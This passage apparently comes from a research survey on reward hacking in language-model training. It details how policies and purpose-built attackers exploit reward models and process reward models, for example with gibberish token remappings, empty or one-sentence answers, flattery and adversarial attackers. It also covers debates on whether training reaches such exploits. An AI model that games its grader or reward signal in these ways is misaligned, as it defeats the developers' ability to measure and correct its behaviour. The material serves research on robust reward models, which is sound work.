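An exploit may also require skill that a small policy lacks. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote the rewards by hand, so the flaws were known in advance. They varied the agents' network size by two to four orders of magnitude and, in some settings, also varied training time, the precision of actions and the quality of observations.

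For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of these cases the decline was abrupt. One agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the flawed reward was based on high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the people on the ramp stayed stuck. Tests with smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

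Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount, though they compared only these two sizes. More recent studies of language models also disagree about the effect of capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports Pan and colleagues. It found that in one coding environment, models hacked only above a certain size, at which they also became able to predict what the flawed evaluator would accept.

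Other papers found less hacking in stronger models. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weak models did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* found that larger models hacked less, yet a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two rewards. *Kevin* replaced a 7-billion-parameter model that often copied the reference program with a more capable 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model still hacked sometimes, by rewriting only the trivial operations and leaving those that take a lot of computation unchanged.

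These results are compatible if greater capability both brings more exploits within the policy's reach and makes honest success more common, so that exploits have more competition. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) isolated the second effect in models that stopped hacking partway through training and later returned to it. The researchers limited how many correct responses could count toward each update, and hacking came back sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking. A low hacking rate on easy tasks may therefore not last when the same policy trains on harder ones, even if its size and the reward stay the same.

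### Reaching a rare exploit in stages

Most runs will not find the one-in-a-hundred-million exploit if only the complete exploit earns a reward. Suppose it combines four features, such as a confident opening or an irrelevant table, and each feature appears independently in 1% of the starting model's responses. All four then appear together once in a hundred million responses. If the reward model adds 2 points only for the full combination, the policy gets no reward signal toward the exploit until it samples all four features in one response.

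If the reward model instead adds half a point for each feature, a batch of 1,000 responses contains about ten examples of each, and training can reinforce them separately. Once each feature appears in half of the responses, one response in 16 has all four. At the optimum for $\beta=0.1$, each feature appears in about 60% of responses and the full combination in 13%. Training has therefore reached a combination that the policy almost never produced at first, through steps that each raised the reward.

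Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a related result for correct answers in a simplified language model. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response of $N$ tokens, with $k$ choices for each token. A policy that guesses at random finds it with probability $k^{-N}$, which is again one in a hundred million for ten choices and eight tokens. If only the complete answer is rewarded and the starting model does little better than guessing, the number of scored responses needed can grow exponentially with $N$. A reward that checks the response after every token removes this exponential growth. In their experiment, correct answers that started with a probability near zero stayed there when only the complete answer was rewarded, but became more likely when every token was checked.

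Partial rewards can also lead a policy away from the best-scoring response. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that if a starting model rarely makes the right choice at a step, training can get stuck reinforcing an inferior method that sometimes earns the reward. A policy may likewise settle on decent ordinary answers and never reach a higher-scoring exploit.

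A learned reward model can give partial credit for an exploit, because its score can rise gradually as a response gains more of the features it overrates. A unit test that returns only pass or fail gives no partial credit. If a process reward model overrates certain steps, a policy may learn an exploit in stages that it would never have sampled all at once.

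## Reward models tested with weak and strong searches

Researchers can find out how many exploits ordinary training misses by running a different search on the same reward model and comparing the results. Bukharin and colleagues kept the usual training method but rewarded the policy for finding errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* kept the usual reward but searched outside natural language. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried fixed edits, a gradient attack and ordinary reinforcement learning on reward models that score mathematical reasoning.

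### An attacker rewarded for finding errors

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors a high score whether or not the response deserves it. Bukharin and colleagues instead trained an attacker, a policy that looks for responses the target reward model overrates. Nobody can compute true quality during training, so they used a second reward model as a stand-in. The method is called Adv-RM, and the attacker's reward is

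$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second reward model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second reward model counts for much more than a high score from the target.

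Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A good answer scores 2 on the target and 1.5 on the second reward model, so the attacker earns $2-15=-13$. A strange answer scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the second model, so it earns $0.5+20=20.5$. Ordinary training would favor the good answer, but the attacker learns to write the strange one. Without the threshold, the attacker could also earn 18 with a terrible answer that scores −2 on both models, even though the target had scored it correctly.

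The method depends on the two reward models making different mistakes. If both overrate the same response, the attacker has no incentive to write it. In the main experiment, the two models differed only in the random order of their training data. Their disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold reward for ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's responses. Strong disagreement was therefore a fairly good sign that a response from the attacker was bad.

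### Ordinary training compared with the attacker

For this experiment, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They relabelled a set of preference pairs with it and trained the target, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, on those labels. By their standard criterion, a search succeeds if it produces two responses that the target and the gold reward rank in opposite orders. Two responses of similar quality can meet this criterion by chance, so the researchers also applied the strict criterion described earlier, which requires the gold reward to rate a response far below average.

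They gave ordinary training every chance to go wrong. The policy performed best after 50 steps, and they continued to 150. They also tried TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, and an attack that rewrites responses in styles such as biblical prose. These are the success rates on 128 training prompts:

| Search | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, three times the best number of steps | 8.3% | 2.9% |
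| Word substitution (TextFooler) | 9.6% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Trained attacker | 99.3% | 92.9% |

On new prompts, the attacker succeeded every time by both criteria, while ordinary training succeeded 7.6% of the time (1.3% by the strict criterion). The comparison somewhat favors the attacker, because it wrote four responses per prompt and the researchers kept the one with the largest disagreement. Without this filtering, the attacker's strict success rate on the training prompts fell to 73%, still far above the rate for ordinary training.

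Most of the attacker's strength came from its reward. Strict success was only 16% without the extra weight on the second reward model, and zero without the threshold. A tester who made either small change to the formula might have concluded that the reward model was nearly unbreakable. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same weakness in an attack on an image defense, where the search ran properly but optimized the wrong objective.

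These results support premise 3, since a different search could find errors for almost every prompt, while even a deliberately excessive training run exposed few of them. But ordinary training missed these errors for a different reason than a gradient attack that gets stuck. Bukharin and colleagues found that the overtrained policy often still wrote good answers with minor faults, such as too much formatting. It had raised its score mostly in ways that the gold reward also accepted. The low rate therefore described that policy accurately, but it greatly understated how exploitable the reward model was.

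### Larger reward models and different judges

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. No gold reward model was available, so human annotators compared about 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced them. These success rates use only the standard criterion:

| Reward model | Word substitution | Ordinary training | Trained attacker |
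|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Ordinary training again ran for three times the best number of steps, 240 in this case. Its success rates are higher than in the first experiment, but some of these successes may be pairs of similar quality that the annotators happened to rank the other way.

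The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. For the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 24% with Llama 405B and 83% with humans. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the responses that fooled the reward model may also have fooled the language-model judges. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the attacker did better than the other methods on every reward model and with every judge.

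The search found a different fault in each reward model. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter one overrated responses without punctuation. These exploits hardly transferred from one reward model to another, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. A list of exploits found in one reward model may therefore be of little use for predicting the faults of another.

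### Retraining on the attacker's responses

Bukharin and colleagues also used the attacks to improve reward models. They paired each successful attack with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average and labelled the ordinary response as better, which required no new human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, and they stopped there.

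With real preference data, policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in. In the synthetic setting, the best quality a policy reached improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality declined later. Two rounds tripled the computation for the whole procedure, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. The score on RewardBench rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%, so a developer comparing the old and new reward models on that benchmark would have seen almost no difference.

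The final attack's failure is weak evidence that the errors were gone, because retraining could have either removed them or moved them to where this attack did not search, as in Uesato and colleagues' account of obscurity. The longer training runs are better evidence because they are a separate search that was not used in the retraining. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* points out that nobody tested these reward models against standard text attacks.

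Its own experiments show why such a test could matter. The researchers took responses that the benchmark RewardBench 2 labels as worse than a preferred one, and edited them step by step until the reward model scored them above the preferred response. Each attack could try 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. They compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model with one that they had trained on several kinds of attack:

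| Attack | Success, ordinary model | Success, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The reward model looked much more robust after adversarial training when tested with the gradient attack. The training hardly helped against the attack with proposed word swaps, although the average number of steps that attack needed rose from 49 to 83. The word-swap attack uses no gradients, yet it needed about half as many steps as the gradient attack on the ordinary model. In a test on a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search query, a smaller attack budget also made adversarial training look more protective than it was.

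Word substitution thus succeeded on nearly every response here, whereas TextFooler, which also substitutes words, never met the strict criterion of Bukharin and colleagues. TextFooler's search was much weaker. It chose among dozens of versions of an ordinary answer and used only synonyms. Replacing some words with synonyms preserves most of an answer's quality, so the attack had little chance of producing a response with a very low gold reward. The attacks in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* started with a rejected response and only had to raise its score. They had far more attempts, and no judge checked whether the edited text was still worse than the preferred response.

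### A search outside natural language

Bukharin and colleagues' attacker still wrote mostly readable text because it started as an ordinary language model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* removed that restriction with a method called TOMPA. A language model produces a sequence of numbers that each stand for a token, a short piece of text. TOMPA changes which token each number stands for before the reward model sees the response.

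Suppose a policy produces four numbers that stand for "The dog ran home" in its own vocabulary. In another model's vocabulary, the same numbers might stand for a bracket, half an English word, a Czech word and a piece of program code. The reward model scores that second text. The policy can still follow its habits of grammar, but they no longer keep the search within natural language.

The researchers built this mapping in two ways. In one, the policy and the reward model came from different model families, and the researchers decoded the policy's numbers with the reward model's vocabulary. In the other, both models used the same vocabulary, and a fixed random shuffle changed the meaning of nearly every number. The attacker needed only the reward model's scores. The rest was standard GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, except that the researchers switched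 off the KL penalty.

Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had come first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. For each of 100 new prompts, they compared eight responses with an answer by GPT-5:

| Text | Mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | |
| Other model's vocabulary, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |
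| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | +43.78 | 100% |

When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one trained attacker wrote repeated scraps of program code mixed with fragments of several languages. This text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, also failed. The trained attackers beat GPT-5's answer in 97.9% and 92.9% of cases, compared with 1% for random tokens.

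Random tokens resemble the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues added to images of digits. A tester who tried only random tokens would have concluded that the reward model reliably gives gibberish low scores. The untrained policy with the shuffled vocabulary scored even lower than random tokens, but some of its responses scored higher than others, and reinforcement learning could improve the policy by reinforcing those.

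A shorter length limit could also have hidden the exploit. In the version with the other model's vocabulary, the researchers truncated finished responses and scored them again. The first 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above +30. However, an attacker trained with a shorter limit might have found different exploits.

These results show that reward models can be exploited under a very broad threat model, in which a response may be any string of up to 2,048 tokens. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary training. No deployed policy passes its output through such a mapping, and an ordinary policy would have to write the same strings itself, which it is very unlikely to do. For example, Kwa and colleagues used gradient search to find a high-scoring string that no chat model would realistically write, even without a KL penalty.

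The experiment isolates the effect of the starting point. It used an ordinary training algorithm with the ordinary goal of raising the reward model's score. When the algorithm started from a policy whose first attempts were already gibberish, it found meaningless text that scored higher than good answers.

### Process reward models under three kinds of search

In both studies, the specially designed search found far more than the simpler tests. Tiwari and colleagues got a different result with process reward models. They tested Skywork-o1-Open-PRM at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Skywork estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they used the last step's score for the whole solution. The Qwen model is built to find the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score.

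They began with fixed edits to existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length usually moved the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it should. Edits that made a solution wrong or irrelevant should have lowered the score sharply, but did so unevenly:

| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
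| Invented assumption in a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution attached to another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen model's average score fell further than Skywork's on three of the four edits. These averages do not support Tiwari and colleagues' description of Skywork as reliable at detecting a mismatched question and Qwen as largely unable to detect one.

Next they ran a gradient attack. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and searched for up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the average score. Because tokens are discrete, the attack treats each one as a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and follows the gradient through the mixture. A penalty then gradually forces each mixture toward a single token. The researchers tested the finished tokens on eight flawed solutions from the 2025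 competition. These are the average scores with 100 tokens:

| Process reward model | 2024 problems, no added tokens | 2024 problems, added tokens | 2025 problems, no added tokens | 2025 problems, added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The smaller Skywork model failed badly. The tokens that worked against it were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", and they also worked on problems not used in the attack. The larger Skywork model was only slightly affected. The Qwen model appeared to resist completely, since the tokens lowered its score on both sets of problems.

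Finally, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems with GRPO, using only a process reward model's scores. With the Qwen reward model, which had withstood the gradient attack, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematical error, so no step received a low score.

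Against the smaller Skywork model, the policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. Its solutions were elaborate and wrong. To see how much of the gain came from style, the researchers rephrased solutions to the 2025 problems without changing their mathematics. The trained policy's average score was 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The starting policy had scored 0.246, so the share of the gain that disappeared was

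$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The remaining 57% survived rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved. A policy can also exploit a reward model through the content of its steps, for instance by adding calculations that look relevant but don't help solve the problem.

### Why training beat the gradient attack

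The Qwen result resembles one of the five warning signs of masked gradients, which is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones. Reinforcement learning succeeded almost at once using only the reward model's scores, while the gradient attack failed despite having full access to the model.

The match is imperfect because the warning sign applies only when both attackers work under the same threat model, and here the two searches could use different responses. The gradient attack had to keep the flawed solution and could only insert tokens between the question and the solution. As long as a wrong step remained, that step's low score could determine the result. The policy could leave out the solution altogether. Even a perfect gradient search might therefore have failed, and a tester who typed in the policy's one sentence by hand would have found the error without any search.

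The gradient attack may have been weak as well. The Qwen model's score on the 2024 problems was lower with 100 optimized tokens inserted than with none. On the larger Skywork model, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50 (0.346 compared with 0.352), although a longer insertion gives the search more tokens to optimize. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to its use of the lowest step score, because raising one step's score tends to lower another's. That may be right, but a poor optimizer would produce similar results.

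The sample is also very small, with only eight solutions in each set. Before any attack, the Qwen model's average score was 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other, a difference larger than the effect of the added tokens. The policy in the training runs had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the competition problems, so it produced few honest solutions that could earn reward instead of the exploit.

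### The same exploit in other training runs

The empty answer is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one small model, since larger policies have produced it too. *Stop Summation* (2025) trained policies with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems, using a different process reward model. Whenever that model was the only source of reward, training eventually ended in hacking. Some policies wrote "Thank you." or nothing.

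The paper attributes this to such reward models scoring each step using only the text up to that point, so the score cannot reflect that nothing follows. A polite phrase or a sensible first sentence contains no mistake, and there is no later step where the missing solution could lower the score.

How soon hacking appeared depended on how the training algorithm combined the step scores. When it added them up, training collapsed at step 25. When it used approximately the lowest score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. Hacking then appeared at step 270. A developer who stopped at step 200 would have had a better policy and seen no sign of hacking, even though an empty answer could still exploit the reward model.

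In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) compared two process reward models that differed only in how they were trained. One learned from human labels on each step, and the other from a language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. The researchers first used each model to pick the best of eight solutions generated by a fixed policy. The two performed about equally under this weak search, with average accuracy on three benchmarks of 60.0% for the model that learned from human labels and 60.1% for the other.

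Reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty separated them clearly:

| Policy | Reward model with human labels | Reward model without human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers from about step 30 | One-step answers from about step 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking within 50 steps | No hacking in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred steps | No hacking in 532 steps |

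Each combination was run with three random seeds. The one-step answers were correct opening sentences that named a method but didn't carry it out, and the paper's examples scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Picking the best of eight was very unlikely to expose either fault, because a policy that normally writes full solutions rarely writes an empty one.

A run without hacking is also hard to interpret, as the column for the reward model without human labels shows. A developer who had trained only the two mathematics policies would have seen no hacking in six runs, but the same reward model gave nearly the maximum score to unfinished answers once a third policy began to write them.

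### No search was strongest everywhere

In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, the stronger search was different for each of the two process reward models with the clearest failures. On the smaller Skywork model, the gradient attack raised the score to 0.954, while training raised it to a little over 0.8. On the Qwen model, the gradient attack failed, but training reached the maximum score. Against the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked, ordinary training was among the weaker searches, even when run for three times the useful number of steps.

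The policy's outputs before training probably explain much of this. Many worked solutions begin with a sentence like the one that fooled the Qwen model, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it. By contrast, instruction-tuned models rarely repeat the prompt as their whole answer or leave out all punctuation, and good answers to everyday requests already earn high scores. Ordinary training is therefore a strong test for exploits close to what the policy already does, especially on problems it cannot solve honestly, but a weak test for exploits it would almost never write. The gibberish found through a remapped vocabulary is an extreme example.

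## Whether training will find an exploit that exists

An attacker searches for the worst response that a reward model scores highly, whereas a training run starts from one policy and updates it according to the scores. An exploit that the run never reaches does no harm in that run, however badly the reward model overrates it. Premise 4 is that longer training, a stronger policy or another optimizer will reach the exploit. A successful attack on a reward model cannot establish this, because the premise is about how policies change during training.

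### Errors that never enter an update

The objection follows from the way policy-gradient training works. Write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, $R = Q + e$. The gradient then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

The first part pushes the policy toward better responses. Any harm that the reward model's errors can do at that step comes from the second part, which weights each error by how often the current policy writes that response.

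Training depends on differences between scores, so an error that every response shares has no effect on average. The three-point bonus for answers over 1,000 words therefore changes a policy only while the policy writes both short and long answers.

In the programming experiments of Deng and colleagues, an average run scored about 59,000 responses. Suppose a second reward model gave those responses the same scores and gave absurd scores to everything else. With the same random draws, training against it would produce exactly the same policy, however exploitable the second model was.

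On this view, a reward model only has to correctly rank the responses that the policy writes during training. This requirement is much weaker than withstanding a search over all permitted responses, and a developer can check it by reading samples.

### Turner's case against robust graders

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), defends a broader version of this view. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he criticizes a three-step strategy. Developers first write an objective that captures what they want extremely well, which he calls robust grading. They then train an AI on this objective, and finally try to make the AI care about nothing else.

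Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds, but whose aim is to find plans that a grader rates as producing many diamonds. Any plan that fools the grader serves this aim as well as a plan that makes diamonds, and may serve it better. Turner is 95% confident that such objectives will have inputs that fool them, because there are exponentially many possible inputs, the AI searching them would be superintelligent, and real tasks lack a precise definition of success.

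So Turner expects graders to be exploitable, but he doesn't think they need to be robust, because a developer can train with a grader without building an AI whose goal is a high grade. He writes that "loss functions chisel circuits into networks". Each reward produces a gradient on data the network has seen, and the gradient changes how the network behaves later. In his view, a grader therefore doesn't have to match the goals the developer wants the AI to have.

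In dog training, for example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. This reward would be easy to exploit if it were permanent, but it is useful early in training, and the trainer stops giving it once the dog has progressed.

Turner also points to humans, whose brains reward them for things such as eating sugar. He cites a woman whose doctors placed an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found that the current gave her erotic pleasure, and over two years she neglected her family and hygiene to keep pressing the button that delivered it. Human reward circuitry is therefore highly exploitable, but people commonly grow up to care about their friends and families. Turner concludes that good values can develop under a reward that would fail badly if someone optimized it directly.

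The same case supports premise 4. Most people never exploit their reward circuitry this way because they have no electrode. Once the woman had one, the exploit took over much of her life. The fact that other people don't do the same is no reason to think their brains are built differently from hers.

Turner's argument depends on two assumptions. One is that training changes the policy only through rewards on responses the policy has produced, which is accurate for the algorithms used on language models. The other is that the trained system doesn't search for whatever scores well. Turner thinks AI systems probably won't end up mainly pursuing their own reward, but he offers this as a prediction. If a policy learns to reason about what its grader will accept, it starts to resemble the diamond planner he warns against.

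He still says that, all else being equal, it is better to reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior, so he doesn't claim that developers can ignore errors in the rewards they give. He concedes that his account still lacked experimental support, and that he would become more pessimistic if it had produced no verified insights within about a year. His argument removes the need for a reward model that is right everywhere, but it doesn't establish how often real reward models are wrong about responses that policies actually write.

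### Training and computer security

A related argument is that people who worry about exploits borrow too much from computer security. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attacks on a network. Attackers learn which 1% get through and use those, so the filter soon blocks almost nothing. A training method that works 99% of the time doesn't decay in this way, because gradient descent isn't trying to defeat it. Users do attack finished chatbots and adapt their methods, but that is a separate matter from how the training algorithm behaves.

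Training can exploit a reward model's errors without any intent to do so, because it changes the policy in response to the scores. Suppose all responses deserve the same score, but the reward model scores 1% of the starting policy's responses 2 units too high. The optimal policy writes these overrated responses about 36% of the time with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.5, and about 89% of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.3. The starting policy already wrote them, so training only had to make them more common.

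High accuracy on the starting policy's responses therefore gives less protection than the comparison with security suggests. The argument is much stronger for errors on responses that the policy never writes, because training has no existing share of them to increase.

### The reward model as a target

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR AI, takes the opposite side. It distinguishes the main system, which will eventually act in the world, from helper systems, such as reward models, that train or check it. The essay assumes that helpers have exploitable errors and examines when the main system will exploit them.

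Its answer depends on two things. The first is incentive: exploitation is more likely if the helper's output is the signal that training tries to raise. The second is ability, which includes the main system's computing resources and how much it knows about the helper. The essay gives its own subjective ratings for several approaches, including these four:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
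|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight with AI assistance, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tools that only audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation learning puts little pressure on a model to find exploits because it only trains the model to match examples. Audit tools provide no training signal, but they can still create some pressure. If developers abort or adjust a run whenever an audit looks bad, they select for runs that pass the audit, much as researchers can overfit to a test set. Reinforcement learning trains the policy directly on the reward model's output. According to the essay, exploiting the reward model is therefore part of what the policy is trained to do, which would explain why reward hacking is so common.

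This is right about the objective, since training raises the probability of a sampled exploit for the same reason it raises that of a good answer. But a high incentive doesn't give the policy a way to find an exploit. The FAR AI essay itself allows that the "adversary" may in practice be a fairly stupid optimization process such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters.

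Both sides therefore accept that a determined search would break the grader and that an ordinary optimizer may search badly. They disagree mainly about how much of the space of bad responses a realistic training run will cover.

The essay describes an experiment in the board game Go in which a targeted attack found an exploit that training had missed. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. The same exploit worked against two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

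KataGo had learned largely by playing against itself, a setting in which finding a weakness wins games, yet its training had not removed this one. Supporters of the objection can point out that an enormous amount of training failed to expose the flaw, and that KataGo still played superbly. But the flaw mattered once a different optimizer searched for it, which is one of the routes listed in premise 4. The corresponding risk for a reward model is that someone reuses it with another policy or training method after a clean first run.

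### Correcting the reward model during training

During training, developers can collect human judgments on the policy's latest responses and use them to retrain the reward model. If the policy has begun to exploit an error, the exploit appears among those responses, people mark it down, and the next reward model no longer overrates it.

Critics of the essay have replied on this basis that a lack of robustness mainly means training needs more human labels. They say the reward model will always have exploits somewhere, but it only needs to be right near the current policy. Each round of feedback lets the policy move a little further before the scores become unreliable, so a fragile reward model needs more rounds, and more labels, than a sturdy one. The critics add that larger models have tended to learn from fewer labels, so the number needed should fall.

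How many corrections this takes depends on how they generalize. Suppose 20 stylistic tricks each fool a reward model, separately or in any combination. If correcting a trick once stops that trick from working in every combination, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction fixes only the exact combination that people saw, the reward model needs $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ corrections, which would take about 20 years at 1,000 a week. A reward model that generalized this poorly would be of little use, since its purpose is to predict judgments that people have not yet made.

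The critics can fairly answer that nobody needs to correct all million combinations, because the policy will try only some of them. But success then depends on which ones the policy tries after each correction. If it moves to a neighboring combination each time one is blocked, the developer may have to correct a great many.

Experiments with retrained reward models fall between the two extremes. Bukharin and colleagues delayed hacking in later policies with two rounds of retraining. Those policies were not copying the attacker's responses, so the corrections must have generalized to some extent. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, however, adversarial training barely reduced the success of one kind of word substitution. Neither experiment repeated the full cycle of human feedback and policy training many times, so neither shows how the number of corrections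 grows.

Corrections also have to arrive in time. Take an invented run in which an exploit starts at 0.1% of responses and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.2:

| Training step | Share of responses that are exploits | Expected exploits among 200 labelled responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3.7% | 7 |
| 40 | 60% | 119 |
| 50 | 90% | 180 |

People who label 200 responses at the start will probably see no exploits. At step 20 they should see several, while the policy is still mostly sound. By step 50, most of the policy's responses are exploits. Checking every 20 steps would therefore work here, but checking every 100 would be too infrequent.

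Real reward hacking can happen this fast. In *Stop Summation*, one policy collapsed at step 25. One concern in the essay is that a policy trained on human feedback may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, and such a fast collapse makes this plausible wherever feedback is slow or expensive. But an empty answer is easy to recognize, and a developer who catches it can return to an earlier version of the policy and lose little more than the computation.

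That makes some failures fairly harmless. Critics of the essay go further and suggest that an exploited reward model will usually just produce a worse product, which gives companies a strong reason to fix it early. This holds when the failure is obvious. But a policy may also learn responses that mislead the people giving feedback, whose corrections then reinforce the problem. The flattery Lambert describes in GPT-4o is a mild example of behavior that people can reward but would not endorse on reflection.

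A more careful procedure would prevent the policy from keeping anything it learned from an exploit. The developer would train the policy for a while, collect human feedback on its responses and retrain the reward model. The developer would then return the policy to its previous checkpoint and repeat that stretch of training with the corrected rewards, moving on only when the new responses satisfied the human judges. This needs more labels and computation than ordinary training, and the difference would be a rough measure of how much extra work the reward model's weakness causes.

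Removing the reward model doesn't fully solve the problem. Direct preference optimization trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate network to attack. But its formula comes from the same objective of high reward with a KL penalty, so the policy can still learn the wrong behavior from the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that quality under such methods rises and then falls along the same kind of curve as it does with a separate reward model.

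Frequent feedback is also easiest when the policy needs little training. If the starting model can already do a task, a short run may make it reliable. Teaching it something it cannot yet do takes many more steps, and the human judgments may also be harder to obtain. A developer who found little hacking in the first kind of run has therefore learned much less about the second.

### How an exploit comes within reach

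Whether a run finds an exploit depends first on how likely the policy is to write it. If a response has probability $p$, it takes about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A run of 59,000 responses would therefore probably contain anything that the starting policy writes more than about once in 20,000 responses. A run a thousand times larger would probably contain anything it writes more than about once in 20 million.

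The difference between those numbers is small for text, because more sampling is a very slow way to reach words that a language model is unlikely to produce. Suppose an exploit requires several words that each have a 1% chance of appearing at the right point. Two such words appear together with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a run of 59,000 responses would contain the pair about six times. For three words the probability is 1 in a million, and for five it is 1 in 10 billion. The run that is a thousand times larger makes up for only one and a half more such words.

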